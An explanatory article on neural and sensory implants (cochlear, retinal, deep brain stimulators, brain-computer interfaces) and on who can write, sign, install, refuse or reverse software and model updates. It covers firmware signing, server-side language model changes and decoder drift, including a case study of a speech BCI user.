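# Who controls updates to AI-enabled neural and sensory implants

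## How neural and sensory implants work and where their software runs

Neural implants are devices that surgeons place in the brain, the spinal cord or elsewhere in the nervous system to stimulate neurons, suppress them or record from them. Some sit in the ear or the eye and replace a lost sense. They work through electrodes, small conducting contacts that pass current to nerve tissue or pick up its voltage, and nearly all of them depend on software. That software can change after the operation. The maker may correct a fault or add a feature, a clinician may adjust a setting, and someone must refit the machine-learning models in some devices as the patient's signals drift. The hardware stays in the body for years or decades, so a patient who dislikes a change cannot simply buy a rival product, as a phone owner can.

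The implanted part rarely works alone. An implant system also includes whatever the implant needs to function: an external processor, a charger, the programmer a clinician uses to adjust it, a phone app, and sometimes a cloud service (software on servers that the maker runs or rents).

### The main kinds of device

A cochlear implant gives a sense of hearing to people with severe or total hearing loss. It bypasses the damaged inner ear and stimulates the auditory nerve. *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026) gives 1969 as the date of the first cochlear implant that a patient's immune system did not reject.

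Retinal implants stimulate the surviving cells at the back of the eye. The American company Science Corporation makes one, called PRIMA, for people with advanced macular degeneration. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and the glasses project it as near-infrared light onto a chip under the retina. According to Science Corporation (2026), the chip measures 2 by 2 millimetres and turns the light into electrical stimulation. The picture is narrow, and Landymore (2026), in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*, quotes the company's chief executive comparing it to looking through a straw.

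Deep brain stimulators send pulses through thin wires, called leads, to structures deep in the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared them for Parkinson's disease and essential tremor in 1997, for dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contraction, in 2003, and for epilepsy in 2018. Spinal cord stimulators deliver similar pulses beside the spinal cord to relieve chronic pain. In both devices, a pulse generator under the skin holds the battery and the stimulation program.

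A responsive epilepsy stimulator records brain activity and adjusts its stimulation accordingly, which is called closed-loop stimulation. The best-known example, made by the American company NeuroPace, sits in the skull and delivers brief pulses when it detects electrical patterns that tend to precede or begin a seizure.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands, text or speech, usually for someone who has lost movement or their voice to paralysis. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) groups implanted BCIs by whether their electrodes lie inside the cortex (the brain's outer layer), on its surface, or in a vein beside it. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander) describes a stroke patient whose implant, from the German company Cortec,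 both stimulated his brain to support his motor recovery and let him control a computer. Science Corporation also markets PRIMA as a BCI, but PRIMA sends signals inward without recording from the brain, so "retinal implant" is a clearer name.

### One sound through a cochlear implant

A cochlear implant picks up sound through microphones on a processor behind the ear. The processor digitises the sound, reduces noise and splits the rest into frequency bands. Each band corresponds to one electrode in the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, and current designs have 12 to 22 of them. A kettle's whistle, for example, falls mostly into one or two high bands, so it should reach electrodes near the cochlea's entrance, where a healthy ear registers high pitches.

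The processor must then decide how much current to send. It consults the patient's map, a table that holds two values for every electrode: T, the weakest level the patient can hear, and C, the strongest that is still comfortable. A common rule is

level = T + p × (C − T)

where p runs from 0 for the faintest sound the processor passes on to 1 for the loudest. If T is 100 and C is 180 on the relevant electrode, a moderately loud whistle with p = 0.5 produces a level of 140. Load the map of another patient, with T at 50 and C at 90, and the same whistle produces 70, which the first patient cannot hear at all. An error in the opposite direction would make ordinary sounds painfully loud. No code has changed in either case, only a few stored numbers.

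A coil held on the scalp by a magnet sends these instructions and power through the skin by radio. The implanted receiver, which has no battery in most models, decodes the instructions and releases the pulses. The auditory nerve then carries the resulting signals to the brain. The patient hears nothing through the implant when the processor is taken off.

Most of the software that shapes hearing runs outside the head. An audiologist writes the map with fitting software on a clinic computer, which is the clinician's programmer for this kind of device. A phone app lets the patient change the volume or switch between listening programs, and some makers offer remote checks through a cloud service. The implant itself contains firmware, low-level software stored in a device that runs its hardware. For most of the technology's history, the implanted circuits did a fixed job that nobody expected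 to change after surgery, but Cochlear, an Australian manufacturer, now sells the Nexa, an implant with upgradeable firmware.

Stimulators for the brain and spinal cord store their program in a pulse generator inside the body and keep running it between clinic visits. If the clinician's programmer became unavailable, a deep brain stimulator would keep delivering its last settings until the battery ran down, whereas a cochlear implant stops providing sound as soon as its external processor fails.

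### One intended movement through a BCI

When a person with paralysis tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the region that directs movement, can still fire even though the signal never reaches the muscles. Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, picks up this activity with electrodes on flexible threads that a surgical robot inserts into the brain. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the threads connect to an implant in the skull, and software interprets the activity as a command for a computer.

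The voltages are minute, so the implanted electronics first amplify and digitise them. Sending everything by radio would drain the battery, so firmware picks out or compresses the useful part and transmits it through the skin. Earlier research systems used a cable instead. In BrainGate, a long-running American research programme, a connector passed through the scalp. Xing and colleagues report 68 device-related adverse events among its 14 participants between 2004 and 2021, of which 35 were irritation or related skin changes at the surgical site or connector.

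Next, the decoder, a model usually learned from data, turns the recorded neural signals into an intended movement, word or other output. To fit it, the research team asks the user to attempt known movements, such as following a target on a screen, and the software learns which patterns of firing go with which direction. In daily use, it infers the direction from the firing. Speech decoders work similarly but produce language. The implant of Paradromics, a company in Texas, is designed to record single neurons and send the data through intact skin to an external computer, and the system returns the decoded words as text and a synthetic voice.

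Finally, the command has to reach an ordinary device. In May 2025, Apple announced a protocol that lets BCIs control its products, so BCI makers don't have to write a separate interface for every app. Apple's software updates can therefore also affect what the patient can do.

The table sets out where each layer of software runs in the two systems.

| Software layer | In a cochlear implant | In a BCI | Can the hardware under it be replaced without surgery? |
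|---|---|---|---|
| Implant firmware | Reads the coil's instructions and releases pulses | Digitises, compresses and transmits neural signals | No |
| Processor software | Filters sound and applies the map | Runs the decoder, usually on an external computer | Yes |
| Clinician's programmer | Measures T and C and writes the map | Calibrates the decoder, often with trial staff present | Yes |
| Phone or computer app | Changes volume and listening program | Shows the cursor, keyboard or decoded text | Yes |
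| Cloud service | Stores records and supports remote checks | May store recordings, train models or suggest text | Yes, while someone runs a compatible service |

### What only surgery can replace

Everything outside the skin can in principle be replaced, as long as someone still makes a part that works with the implant. Replacing the electrodes, leads or implanted electronics requires an operation, as does removing the implant (explantation). Patients whose stimulator has a non-rechargeable battery need surgery every few years anyway to have the whole unit replaced, because the battery and electronics share one sealed case.

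Synchron, an American company with Australian origins, ran into this limit in 2026. Its Stentrode is a mesh tube with electrodes that a surgeon threads up through the jugular vein until it rests beside the motor cortex. Citeline's *Synchron Announces Positive Results From Stentrode BCI Study, Plans For Pivotal Study* explains that a lead connects it to a unit in the chest, which transmits wirelessly to an external device. The first generation still needed a receiver worn on the chest and a cable to a computer. The second uses Bluetooth instead and has fewer electrodes. In November 2026 Synchron paused enrolment in its trial of this version because of a performance problem with the internal lead. The Chinese business news site Huxiu reported in *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) that the company had found no safety problem and the FDA had not asked for the pause.

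Better software can extract more information from a weak signal, but it can't repair a broken lead or move an electrode. Huxiu cites a 2025 preprint on ten Stentrode recipients in which signals were stronger when the electrodes covered more of the primary motor cortex. The surgeon determines that coverage during the operation. Electrodes also age. Researchers examined 980 microelectrodes that had spent roughly two and a half to six years in three people's brains and found damage to the materials, though how the damage related to electrical performance varied with the type of electrode.

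### How many people have them, and what is on sale

Cochlear implants have been used far more widely than permanent BCIs for motor control. Surgeons have placed more than one million cochlear implants worldwide, according to a 2022 article cited by Saver and Saver. That figure counts devices placed, not people using one today. Fewer than 200 people had received a permanent BCI for motor control as of 2026.

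Reviews differ on how many people have had implanted BCIs. Xing and colleagues cite one that found 67 participants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another, with broader criteria, that found 214 patients. Both counts are small, but a single user can depend heavily on the device. One woman in the Netherlands used a fully implanted BCI at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only means of starting a conversation. She stopped using it seven and a half years after the operation, when control had become unreliable, although her doctors identified no technical malfunction.

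Cochlear implants, deep brain stimulators and spinal cord stimulators have been on sale for decades. NeuroPace's epilepsy stimulator, which took sixteen years and more than $315 million to reach FDA approval, is also on the US market.

On 13 March 2026, China's regulator approved NEO, an implanted brain-computer interface (BCI) from the Shanghai company Neuracle that helps people with spinal cord injuries recover hand function. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) calls it the first implantable BCI in the highest risk class to receive market approval anywhere, and reports clinical validation in 32 cases. NEO sits outside the brain's tough outer membrane, unlike Neuralink's threads, which penetrate the cortex.

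PRIMA followed in July, when it received the CE mark that allows sale in the European Union. Ophthalmology Times' *PRIMA, first brain-computer interface, commercially available in Europe to restore central vision* (2026) reported the launch on 22 July. Science Corporation had acquired the technology after its French developer became insolvent. The company does not sell PRIMA outside the European Economic Area. In the United States, the device has two humanitarian use designations from July 2026, which may speed its review but do not permit sale, according to BrightFocus Foundation's *PRIMA implant brings vision restoration within reach*.

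Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics have no product on the market:

- Neuralink announced in late November 2026 that the FDA had approved the start of LINK, a pivotal trial, the kind of study meant to support an application for sale. It will enrol people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. More than 30 people had taken part in the company's work by then.
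- Synchron had implanted ten first-generation devices by 2025, and the longest-serving user had passed five years. Enrolment for the second generation was still on hold in early December 2026.
- Paradromics implanted its first participant in June 2026, in an early feasibility study. By September she was choosing her own words through the system and had used it on a phone call with her grandchildren.

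### Where learned models already run

Learned models are already routine in BCIs, because the decoder is itself a learned model. Older devices use them less. Several cochlear implant processors on sale contain a classifier, trained on labelled recordings, that detects whether the wearer is hearing speech, noise or music and adjusts the sound processing accordingly. Closed-loop stimulators often use simpler rules. Medtronic's adaptive deep brain stimulator, on the US market since 2025, raises or lowers its output when a brain rhythm crosses thresholds that a clinician has set. A neurologist likewise chooses the patterns that trigger NeuroPace's device.

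Some implant systems now use general-purpose language models in the app layer. In 2024, Synchron introduced a chat feature that uses OpenAI models to suggest replies, so the user can pick one instead of spelling it out letter by letter. Neuralink's interface has also worked with Grok, the chatbot from another of Musk's companies. The language model does not process the neural signal in these systems, but it can still affect what a patient says, and its supplier may revise it for reasons unrelated to implants.

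More ambitious models are still planned or in development. In March 2025, Synchron published a roadmap for Chiral, a large model it intends to train on de-identified brain recordings from many people, but Huxiu cautions that the company has not shown a finished version fit for clinical use. In November 2026, Paradromics announced a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia to speed up speech decoding in its system, which has an experimental licence.

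## What counts as an update and who has the power to make one

An update to an implant system is any change after implantation to the code, model or settings that determine what the system does. This definition is broader than the everyday one, which usually covers only new software, because it includes other changes that patients notice at once. A wrong map or a retrained decoder can change what a patient hears or says even if the rest of the program stays the same.

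Updates come in five main kinds:

- New firmware goes into the implant or the external processor.
- A new model replaces a learned component, such as a BCI's decoder or a cochlear implant processor's sound classifier. Often only a file of numbers changes.
- A changed stimulation setting alters stored values, such as the T and C levels in a map or the pulse strength in a brain stimulator.
- A server change alters software on computers that the maker or a supplier runs. Nothing on the patient's device has to change.
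- A feature switch turns on, or off, code that is already there.

Locked features can leave a maker in control of software that a clinic already has. Audiologists use a program called Custom Sound Pro to fit Cochlear's implants, and some of its functions stay locked until the clinic enters an authorisation key. One is Remote Assist, which lets a clinician adjust a patient's settings during a video call. According to Cochlear's *Custom Sound® Pro software User Guide* (2024), a clinic can deactivate such an option itself but needs a key to reactivate it.

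One kind of update can also force another. When a clinician connects an external processor whose firmware is too old for the current version of Custom Sound Pro, the software updates the firmware automatically. If the patient's stored listening programs are incompatible with the new firmware, the clinician must either erase them and update or disconnect the processor.

### Seven powers over an update

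Control over an update consists of seven powers, which different people may hold. Someone writes the change, such as an engineer producing firmware or an audiologist producing a map. Depending on the change, a regulator, the maker's staff, a clinician or an ethics board may approve it, which means deciding that patients may receive it. Signing marks software as genuine so that the device accepts it, and installing puts it on a particular patient's device.

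The patient has the most at stake in the other three powers. Refusing an update means keeping the current version while the device keeps working. Reversing one means returning to an earlier version. Ending support means no longer supplying updates, compatible parts or the servers the system depends on.

Permission to change an implant's firmware is different from the technical ability to do it. A patient may have the right to go back to last month's version, and the clinic may be willing to help, but neither can do it without software that allows the change.

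Cochlear implant makers already differ over who installs changes to the external processor. Hearing professionals used to perform all of Cochlear's processor firmware updates, but users of some models can now accept them in a phone app. Advanced Bionics requires a clinic visit to update the firmware on its Sky CI M90 processor. For changes to settings, MED-EL (2025) describes a process in which the clinic prepares and sends a new configuration and the user installs it at home. The user can also decline the clinic's request to connect.

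Clinics and users can refuse an update only while the old version still works with the devices and software they need. For example, clinics can set Custom Sound Pro, Cochlear's fitting software, not to download updates. But when Cochlear introduced it to replace an older program, Kyle Longwell told AudiologyOnline that earlier versions would get no further upgrades, and that clinics would need the new program for the Kanso 2 processor and future implants. A clinic that kept the old program could still treat existing patients for a while.

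### How a signed update works

Digital signatures let a device check where its software came from. The maker creates two linked keys. It keeps the signing key secret and stores the other, the public key, in every device it sells. A typical update then goes through six steps:

1. Engineers turn the source code into a file for a particular device model and give it a version number.
2. A computer reduces the file to a short fingerprint, called a hash. Even a tiny change to the file will almost certainly produce a different hash.
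3. The maker combines the hash with the signing key to produce a signature, usually on a guarded machine that never reveals the key.
4. The file and signature travel through the update channel, the route from the author to the device, including any checks along the way. The channel may run through a clinic's computer or the patient's phone.
5. The device calculates the hash for itself and uses the public key to test the signature. It also checks that the file suits its model and has an acceptable version number.
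6. If everything matches, the device writes the new software to a spare area of memory and restarts from it. If the new copy doesn't start properly, the device returns to the old one.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows how the fifth step works. Suppose the public key is (33, 3), the signing key is 7 and the file's hash is 4. The maker calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The device calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the file's hash, so the device accepts the file. If someone alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4 and the device rejects the file. Anyone could work out this signing key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long to make that impractical.

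The holder of the signing key can therefore prevent anyone else from changing the firmware, as long as the check has no flaw. If a hospital engineer wrote a good repair for a faulty implant, the implant would reject the file even if the patient and the regulator had both agreed to it. The maker's source code wouldn't help, because the engineer could build the software but couldn't sign it. If the maker loses the key and has provided no substitute, it can't change the firmware either.

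Signing also affects who can reverse an update. The automatic return in step six only deals with a failed installation. According to Cochlear's *Nucleus® Smart App User Guide for iPhone® and iPod touch®*, an external processor goes back to its previous firmware if the new version fails to download or install correctly. This doesn't help a patient who dislikes an update that installed correctly. Many devices store the highest version number they have run and reject anything lower, so that an attacker can't bring back an old version with a known flaw. This also stops patients and clinicians from going back, though the maker can still give the old code a new version number and sign it again.

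Changes to settings usually need only the clinician's programmer and a login, not a signature, and some research systems may not check signatures at all. Implant makers also publish little about their own checks. Cochlear's *Custom Sound® Pro software Installation Guide* (2025) lists code signing for the program's installer, but this protects the clinic's computer and doesn't show whether Cochlear's implants use code signing too.

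### Cochlear's Nexa: who can change the implant

In July 2025, Cochlear (2025) announced US approval of the Nucleus Nexa and called it the first cochlear implant system with upgradeable firmware in the implant. Users of Cochlear's earlier implants could get new features only through the external processor.

The Nexa's firmware monitors the implant, adjusts how much power the implant requests from the processor and manages the memory that holds the patient's maps. Cochlear says that in rare cases where the implant detects a threat to safety or performance, it can reset itself or lock until the problem is resolved. Future versions of the firmware could add new ways of processing sound and stimulating the nerve. Whoever writes the firmware can therefore influence how the patient hears and when the implant stops.

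The FDA considered the Nucleus Nexa cochlear implant together with related software. *Cochlear™ Nucleus® Nexa™ cochlear implant with Slim Modiolar electrode* (2025), an entry in the US government's AccessGUDID device database, links the implant to supplement 225 of an existing approval, P970051. A companion application covered the same implant series for a system that combines electrical stimulation with amplified sound, along with new and updated processors, the Nucleus Smart App and Custom Sound Pro. The FDA received that application on 9 January 2024 and approved it on 3 July 2025, according to beudamed's copy of the record, *Cochlear Implant With Combined Electrical Stimulation And Acoustic Amplification*. The record includes no rules on who may start an implant update, and the approval does not specify which later changes will need a new review.

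Cochlear tells clinicians that Custom Sound Pro, a program for hearing professionals, can update the implant's firmware. The update therefore probably goes from Cochlear to the clinic's computer, then through the processor and its coil to the implant. A clinician, rather than the patient, would start the last stage. In its less precise description for recipients, Cochlear compares implant updates with those on a mobile phone, although phone owners normally start updates themselves.

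The comparison fits the external processor better. Cochlear's *Getting Started with the Nucleus® 8 Sound Processor*, a guide to the processor's Nexa version, confirms that patients can receive processor firmware through the Smart App. According to Cochlear's FAQ page *Nucleus® Smart App*, the user receives a notice and accepts the update, the firmware downloads in the background, and the user restarts the processor when convenient. Neither document establishes that a Nexa user can update the implant itself from home.

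Updating an implant's firmware probably requires a clinic visit, though Cochlear does not say so. Its clinician guide places Custom Sound Pro under in-clinic care and specifies a programming pod, which connects the processor to the computer. Clinicians can also use the program to make limited adjustments to maps in remote sessions, but Cochlear does not list implant firmware among the things they can change remotely.

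Cochlear also doesn't explain whether a patient can decline an implant update and keep full support. Its *Nucleus® CI1000 Series Implants Important Information* (2025), the US safety document for Nexa recipients, gives advice on head injuries, scuba diving and airport metal detectors, but not on implant firmware updates, refusing them or returning to an earlier version. A patient could prevent an update by staying away from the clinic or taking the coil off before the update began, but Cochlear warns that newer features may require a firmware update.

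Routine care could make it harder for patients to refuse an update. The 2024 guide to Custom Sound Pro, which predates the Nexa, describes automatic updates for outdated processor firmware. If a later version of the software also updates implant firmware automatically, a patient who comes in only to have high-pitched sounds turned down might have to accept new implant firmware first. Cochlear does not say whether this happens.

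Changes to settings are easier to reverse than firmware updates. Clinicians can restore an archived map, and the Nexa can copy the maps in its memory to a replacement processor. But Cochlear describes no way for a patient or clinician to restore earlier implant firmware after a successful update.

### The seven powers in three systems

The table compares the Nexa with a clinician-programmed brain stimulator and an experimental BCI. The last two columns describe usual arrangements, which vary by product and trial. The sponsor is the company or institution legally responsible for the trial.

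| Power | Nexa implant firmware | Clinician-programmed brain stimulator | Experimental BCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Cochlear | Clinician for settings; maker for firmware | Sponsor or research team |
| Approve | Cochlear, with the FDA where its review is necessary | Clinician for settings within the device's approved limits; maker and, where necessary, FDA for firmware | Sponsor, with the FDA and an ethics board where the trial rules require it |
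| Sign | Presumably Cochlear; it does not describe the implant's checks | Maker for firmware, where the device checks signatures; settings normally need no separate signature | Sponsor or supplier, if the system checks signatures |
| Install | Clinician, using Custom Sound Pro; Cochlear does not say whether a visit is necessary | Clinician, using the programmer | Trial staff, in person or remotely |
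| Refuse | Patient can avoid the session; Cochlear does not describe the effect on later support | Patient can decline a change | Participant can decline or leave the trial, but may lose use of the system |
| Reverse | Cochlear describes no route for patients or clinicians | Clinician can restore recorded settings; firmware depends on the maker | Team can reload an old decoder if it kept a copy, though the old decoder may no longer fit the signals |
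| End support | Cochlear | Maker | Sponsor |

A clinician who programs a brain stimulator can write, approve, install and reverse a change of settings without asking the maker each time, so the patient has someone local who can correct a mistake. With the Nexa's firmware, the clinician appears mainly to install updates. A participant in an experimental BCI study often works closely with the people who write the decoder and may find it easy to get a bad change undone, but only while the sponsor pays the team.

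### When the change happens on a server

Suppose a BCI user chooses between replies that a language model suggests, as in Synchron's chat feature. The supplier replaces the model, and the suggestions become more formal and no longer include jokes. This counts as an update even though the electrodes, firmware and decoder are unchanged, because the suggestions are part of what the system does and shape what the user says. A new billing program on the same server would not count, because it does not affect the implant system's functions.

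Server changes can bypass most of the protection that signing offers, because the device checks signatures only on software it installs. It may confirm that it has reached the right server without checking whether the model there has changed. The supplier therefore decides when the change takes effect and whether the old model remains available. A user who objects can turn the suggestions off and spell out every word, which is slower. If the decoder itself ran on the server, turning it off could mean losing speech altogether.

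### Phone makers' indirect control

An operating system update on a phone could stop an implant's app from connecting. The implant and its processor would be unchanged, but the app is part of the implant system, so the phone update also counts as an update to that system, even if nobody at the phone company thought about implants.

The damage from the fault would depend on what other controls the patient has. A person with a Nucleus 8 processor would still hear and could change programs with its button, but would need the app to adjust bass and treble. A BCI user who communicates only through a phone or tablet could be unable to communicate at all until someone fixed the fault.

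Patients have little say over updates to their phone's operating system. They can often postpone one, but Cochlear advises users of its app to keep the operating system current. In its guide to the Nucleus 8, Cochlear (2025) also warns them not to connect the processor to a phone with an altered operating system. Patients may be unable to reverse an update, because Apple usually stops signing an old version of its iPhone software soon after releasing a new one, and iPhones can't install a version that Apple no longer signs.

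Phone makers can also affect which new features patients get. The Nucleus 8 relies on Apple's Made for iPhone scheme and on ASHA, an Android protocol for sending audio to hearing devices. When Cochlear introduced direct streaming from Android phones to an earlier processor, the Nucleus 7, users needed new processor firmware, a new version of the Smart App and a compatible phone running Android 10, AudiologyOnline reported. New phones are one reason for further updates, and Cochlear says processor firmware can extend compatibility to the latest models.

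The 2026 redesign of Cochlear's Smart App shows that a change outside the implant can create a lot of work for users. Cochlear's *The Nucleus® Smart App is Evolving* presented the redesign to clinicians as a fresh look that responded to users' feedback. But iPhone users had to disconnect their processors from the phone and pair them again. Cochlear's *What to do after updating your Nucleus® Smart App for iOS* explains this in 33 steps, some only for people with two processors. During the process, users must take the processor off their head so the app can verify it. Pairing again didn't erase hearing settings, but it could be hard for someone who struggles with phones. Cochlear recommends automatic app updates, so some users may have received the redesign without choosing it.

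Microsoft has a similar position in the clinic, because Custom Sound Pro runs on Windows and Cochlear requires a computer that can receive Windows updates. A Windows fault could therefore delay an update to a Nexa implant even if the phone, processor and implant all worked.

### When users change their own settings

It is useful to count a change of setting as an update only if the change is stored and remains after the device is switched off and on again. Otherwise, turning the volume up for a film would count as an update. On Cochlear's processors, a user's change to microphone sensitivity is ordinary use by this definition, because the default returns after the processor is switched off.

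A new map, by contrast, is a real update, and some patients can write and install one themselves. For Cochlear's older CP800 series processors, a clinician can allow the patient to adjust a map, or even create one, with a handheld remote. The clinician approves this in advance, without seeing the resulting map. On newer processors, a clinician can let the patient adjust bass and treble in the app by up to six current levels (the units of the map) in either direction. The patient can reverse these changes alone with a button in the app that restores the clinician's settings.

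If an engineer with a cochlear implant obtained Custom Sound Pro and a programming pod and raised her own C levels, that would also be an update, even though no clinician had approved it. A signature on the firmware would not stop her, because she would be changing settings with the maker's own program. She might hear speech more clearly, or sounds might become painfully loud. Cochlear forbids modification of its external equipment and voids the warranty if anyone but its own service staff modifies or opens the processor. The safety document does not make clear whether a map she wrote herself would count as a modification.

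## How learned models in implants change over time

The map in a cochlear implant keeps its values until someone changes them, and those values usually go on working. A BCI decoder, however, can become inaccurate while its stored values stay the same, because the same intention gradually comes to produce a different pattern of recorded brain activity. Researchers call this change drift, and it means BCI teams have to refit their decoders repeatedly. Each stored refit counts as an update, although many happen without individual approval.

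### Why a decoder stops fitting its user

Drift has several causes. The brain moves slightly inside the skull, so an electrode may lose contact with one neuron and pick up another. Scar tissue can form around the electrode, and nearby neurons can die or stop firing. The brain also adapts as the user learns to control the device, so the activity behind a movement may change even if the electrodes stay in place. Wilson, Stein and colleagues explain in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* that BCIs with electrodes inside the cortex need frequent recalibration because such changes in neural activity accumulate.

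Changes in the recorded signals can accumulate slowly. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Davis, gave Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, a brain–computer interface for speech. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) found that more than 90% of the electrodes on each of his four arrays still picked up firing neurons after 19 months. On three of the arrays, the pattern of activity during speech also stayed broadly similar. In his published replies to the journal's reviewers, Card suggests that the number of electrodes may have helped. Harrell has 256, whereas most earlier studies used 96 or 128, so a change at a few electrodes affects a smaller share of his signal. The electrodes' impedance, their resistance to alternating current, slowly fell. Card argues that this need not make decoding worse, and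 cites *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants* by Hahn, Stein and colleagues (2025), which covers 20 arrays.

Signals can also change within a day. Card reports that the strength of Harrell's signals differed depending on whether he was awake, sleepy or asleep. When he dozed off with the speech decoder running, the decoder occasionally detected speech that wasn't there and produced nonsense sentences.

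A small example shows how drift turns into a wrong movement. The simplest cursor decoder is a weighted sum:

v = Wx + b

Here x is the list of firing rates at the electrodes, W is the list of weights, one for each electrode, b is a constant and v is the cursor's speed to the right. An implant with two electrodes might have W = [0.5, −0.2] and b = 0. At rest, the electrodes record 10 and 25 spikes per second, so v = 5 − 5 = 0 and the cursor stays still. When the user tries to move the cursor right, they record 18 and 20, so v = 9 − 4 = 5 cm/s.

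Now suppose the first electrode starts to pick up an extra neuron, which adds 4 spikes per second whatever the user intends. The drift is d = [4, 0], and the decoder calculates

W(x + d) + b = (Wx + b) + Wd

The error is Wd = 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 2 cm/s. The cursor slides to the right at 2 cm/s when the user tries to hold it still, and moves at 7 cm/s when she wants 5. Some drift does no harm because the errors cancel out, as they would if d were [2, 5].

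To recalibrate, the software prompts the user to rest or to aim at known targets. It detects a steady excess of 2 cm/s and changes b from 0 to −2. The cursor then stays still when the user rests and moves at 5 cm/s again when the user tries to move it.

A lost electrode is harder to compensate for. If the first electrode fails completely, changing b isn't enough, because only the second still carries information. Its rate falls from 25 at rest to 20 when the user tries to move right, so a weight of −1 and a b of 25 would restore the speeds of 0 at rest and 5 cm/s when trying to move right. The decoder would be right on average, but a random fluctuation of one spike per second at that electrode would change the speed by 1 cm/s instead of 0.2.

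Most current decoders are neural networks, whose errors don't follow such a simple formula. Many systems also remove steady shifts before the signals reach the decoder. For instance, Harrell's speech system rescales each electrode's signal using its average and spread over the previous 5 to 20 utterances, which would remove much of a constant shift like the one in the example.

### Four ways to change a learned model

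Supervised recalibration repeats the original fitting. The user attempts known movements or sentences, so the software has the right answers to learn from. This is reliable, but the user can't do anything else with the device during recalibration.

Self-recalibration avoids the interruption by using the person's ordinary activity. If a user types with a cursor, the software can treat each key she selects as the target of the movements that led to it, and refit the decoder to those movements. It can also use her pauses to track her signals at rest. Wilson and colleagues estimate the user's intended targets with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring a sequence of unseen states, and then retrain the decoder on those estimates. They tested the method in simulations and with one participant over a month, so its reliability across many users remains uncertain.

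The weakness of self-recalibration is that the software can train on its own errors. Suppose drift makes the cursor land on D when the user wanted S, and she leaves the typo alone because the word is still readable. The software may record D as the intended letter and adjust the decoder in a way that makes the same error more frequent.

A maker can also retrain one model on recordings from many users and send the result to all of them. This suits components that do much the same job for everyone, such as the sound classifier in a cochlear implant processor. But a shared model may suit some people poorly. *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* (van Stuijvenberg, Broekman and colleagues, 2024) reports group interviews held in 2022 with 19 people working on cochlear implants, visual implants and speech BCIs. The cochlear implant developers said that an algorithm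 can remove noise well and still leave the listener worse off, because complete noise reduction may distort voices. They discussed optimising an algorithm for each person, but did not consider it feasible with the technology of the time.

A maker or research team can also replace the model with one of a different design. Even if the new model learns from the same recordings, it may respond to the user differently.

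| Change | Data | Who starts it | Who decides whether to keep the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised recalibration | Attempts at known targets or sentences | User, clinician or trial staff | Usually the person who started it |
| Self-recalibration | The user's ordinary activity | Software | The software, by a rule its developers wrote |
| Retraining on many users' data | Pooled recordings | Maker | Maker, with the regulator where its review is necessary |
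| Replacement by a new model | One user's recordings or many users' | Maker or research team | Maker or sponsor, with the regulator where its review is necessary |

### A speech decoder at home for two years

Harrell's system, as Card and colleagues describe it, combines three of these methods but not the fourth, retraining on many users' data. Electrodes in his speech motor cortex send signals to a neural network, which estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. Language models then choose the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. Two other decoders move and click a computer cursor.

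At first he could use the system only with a researcher present. On day 281 after the operation, a change to the trial's FDA permission let his care partners start it, and his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. By day 678 he had used it for more than 3,800 hours and communicated 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words per minute. By his own ratings, the decoder got 53.3% of the sentences completely right and 26.1% mostly right, and he corrected another 12.9%. Accuracy was higher on set sentences shown on a screen, where the newest decoder got 99.2% of words right.

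Software retrained the speech decoder in the background whenever the man with the implant used it for long enough. After five or six new sentences, the software added a small component fitted to that day's signals. It trained on about two-thirds of the new sentences and held back the rest for testing. Each round of training also included some sentences from three earlier days, and the software kept the new version only if it did better on the test sentences.

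Harrell influenced these changes by rating his sentences, because the software treated the ones he marked correct as reliable examples. The researchers warned him that careless ratings could make the decoder worse, and he estimated that he pressed the wrong button for less than 1% of sentences. He could also keep conversations out of later training by switching on a privacy mode, in which the system worked normally but saved nothing. But neither he nor a researcher approved each new version.

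He controlled supervised recalibration more directly. At the start of the day, he could say up to 20 prompted sentences to recalibrate the speech decoder. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface* by Harrell and Card, he describes calibration exercises that take about five minutes each morning. He could also recalibrate the cursor at any time by starting a target game from the menu, for instance when he noticed his control getting worse.

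The researchers decided on the larger changes. They periodically retrained the models on Harrell's accumulated recordings, which took 24 to 36 hours for the newest speech decoder. Around day 600 they replaced the speech decoder with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. On day 654 they also replaced the cursor decoder, and his average calibration time fell from 16.9 to 9.2 minutes a day. The timeline published with *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* has 29 entries between days 147 and 654, or roughly one change every two and a half weeks. Harrell could use the BCI without a researcher present, but he still depended on the team to keep improving and repairing it.

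In one of those repairs, on day 412, the researchers fixed a major bug in the background retraining, and accuracy during everyday use rose immediately. The timeline gives no start date for the bug, so it is unclear how long Harrell had been speaking through a worse decoder than necessary. An automatic check that accepts a new version only if it improves on the previous one can't detect when both are worse than they should be.

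The switch to the transformer went more smoothly. Card and colleagues first tested it on stored recordings and in sessions with set sentences, then introduced it without a practice period. They saw no temporary drop in performance, and when they asked Harrell whether decoding had improved, he answered with "a resounding yes". But they didn't alternate between the old and new decoders, so the size of the improvement in daily conversation is uncertain.

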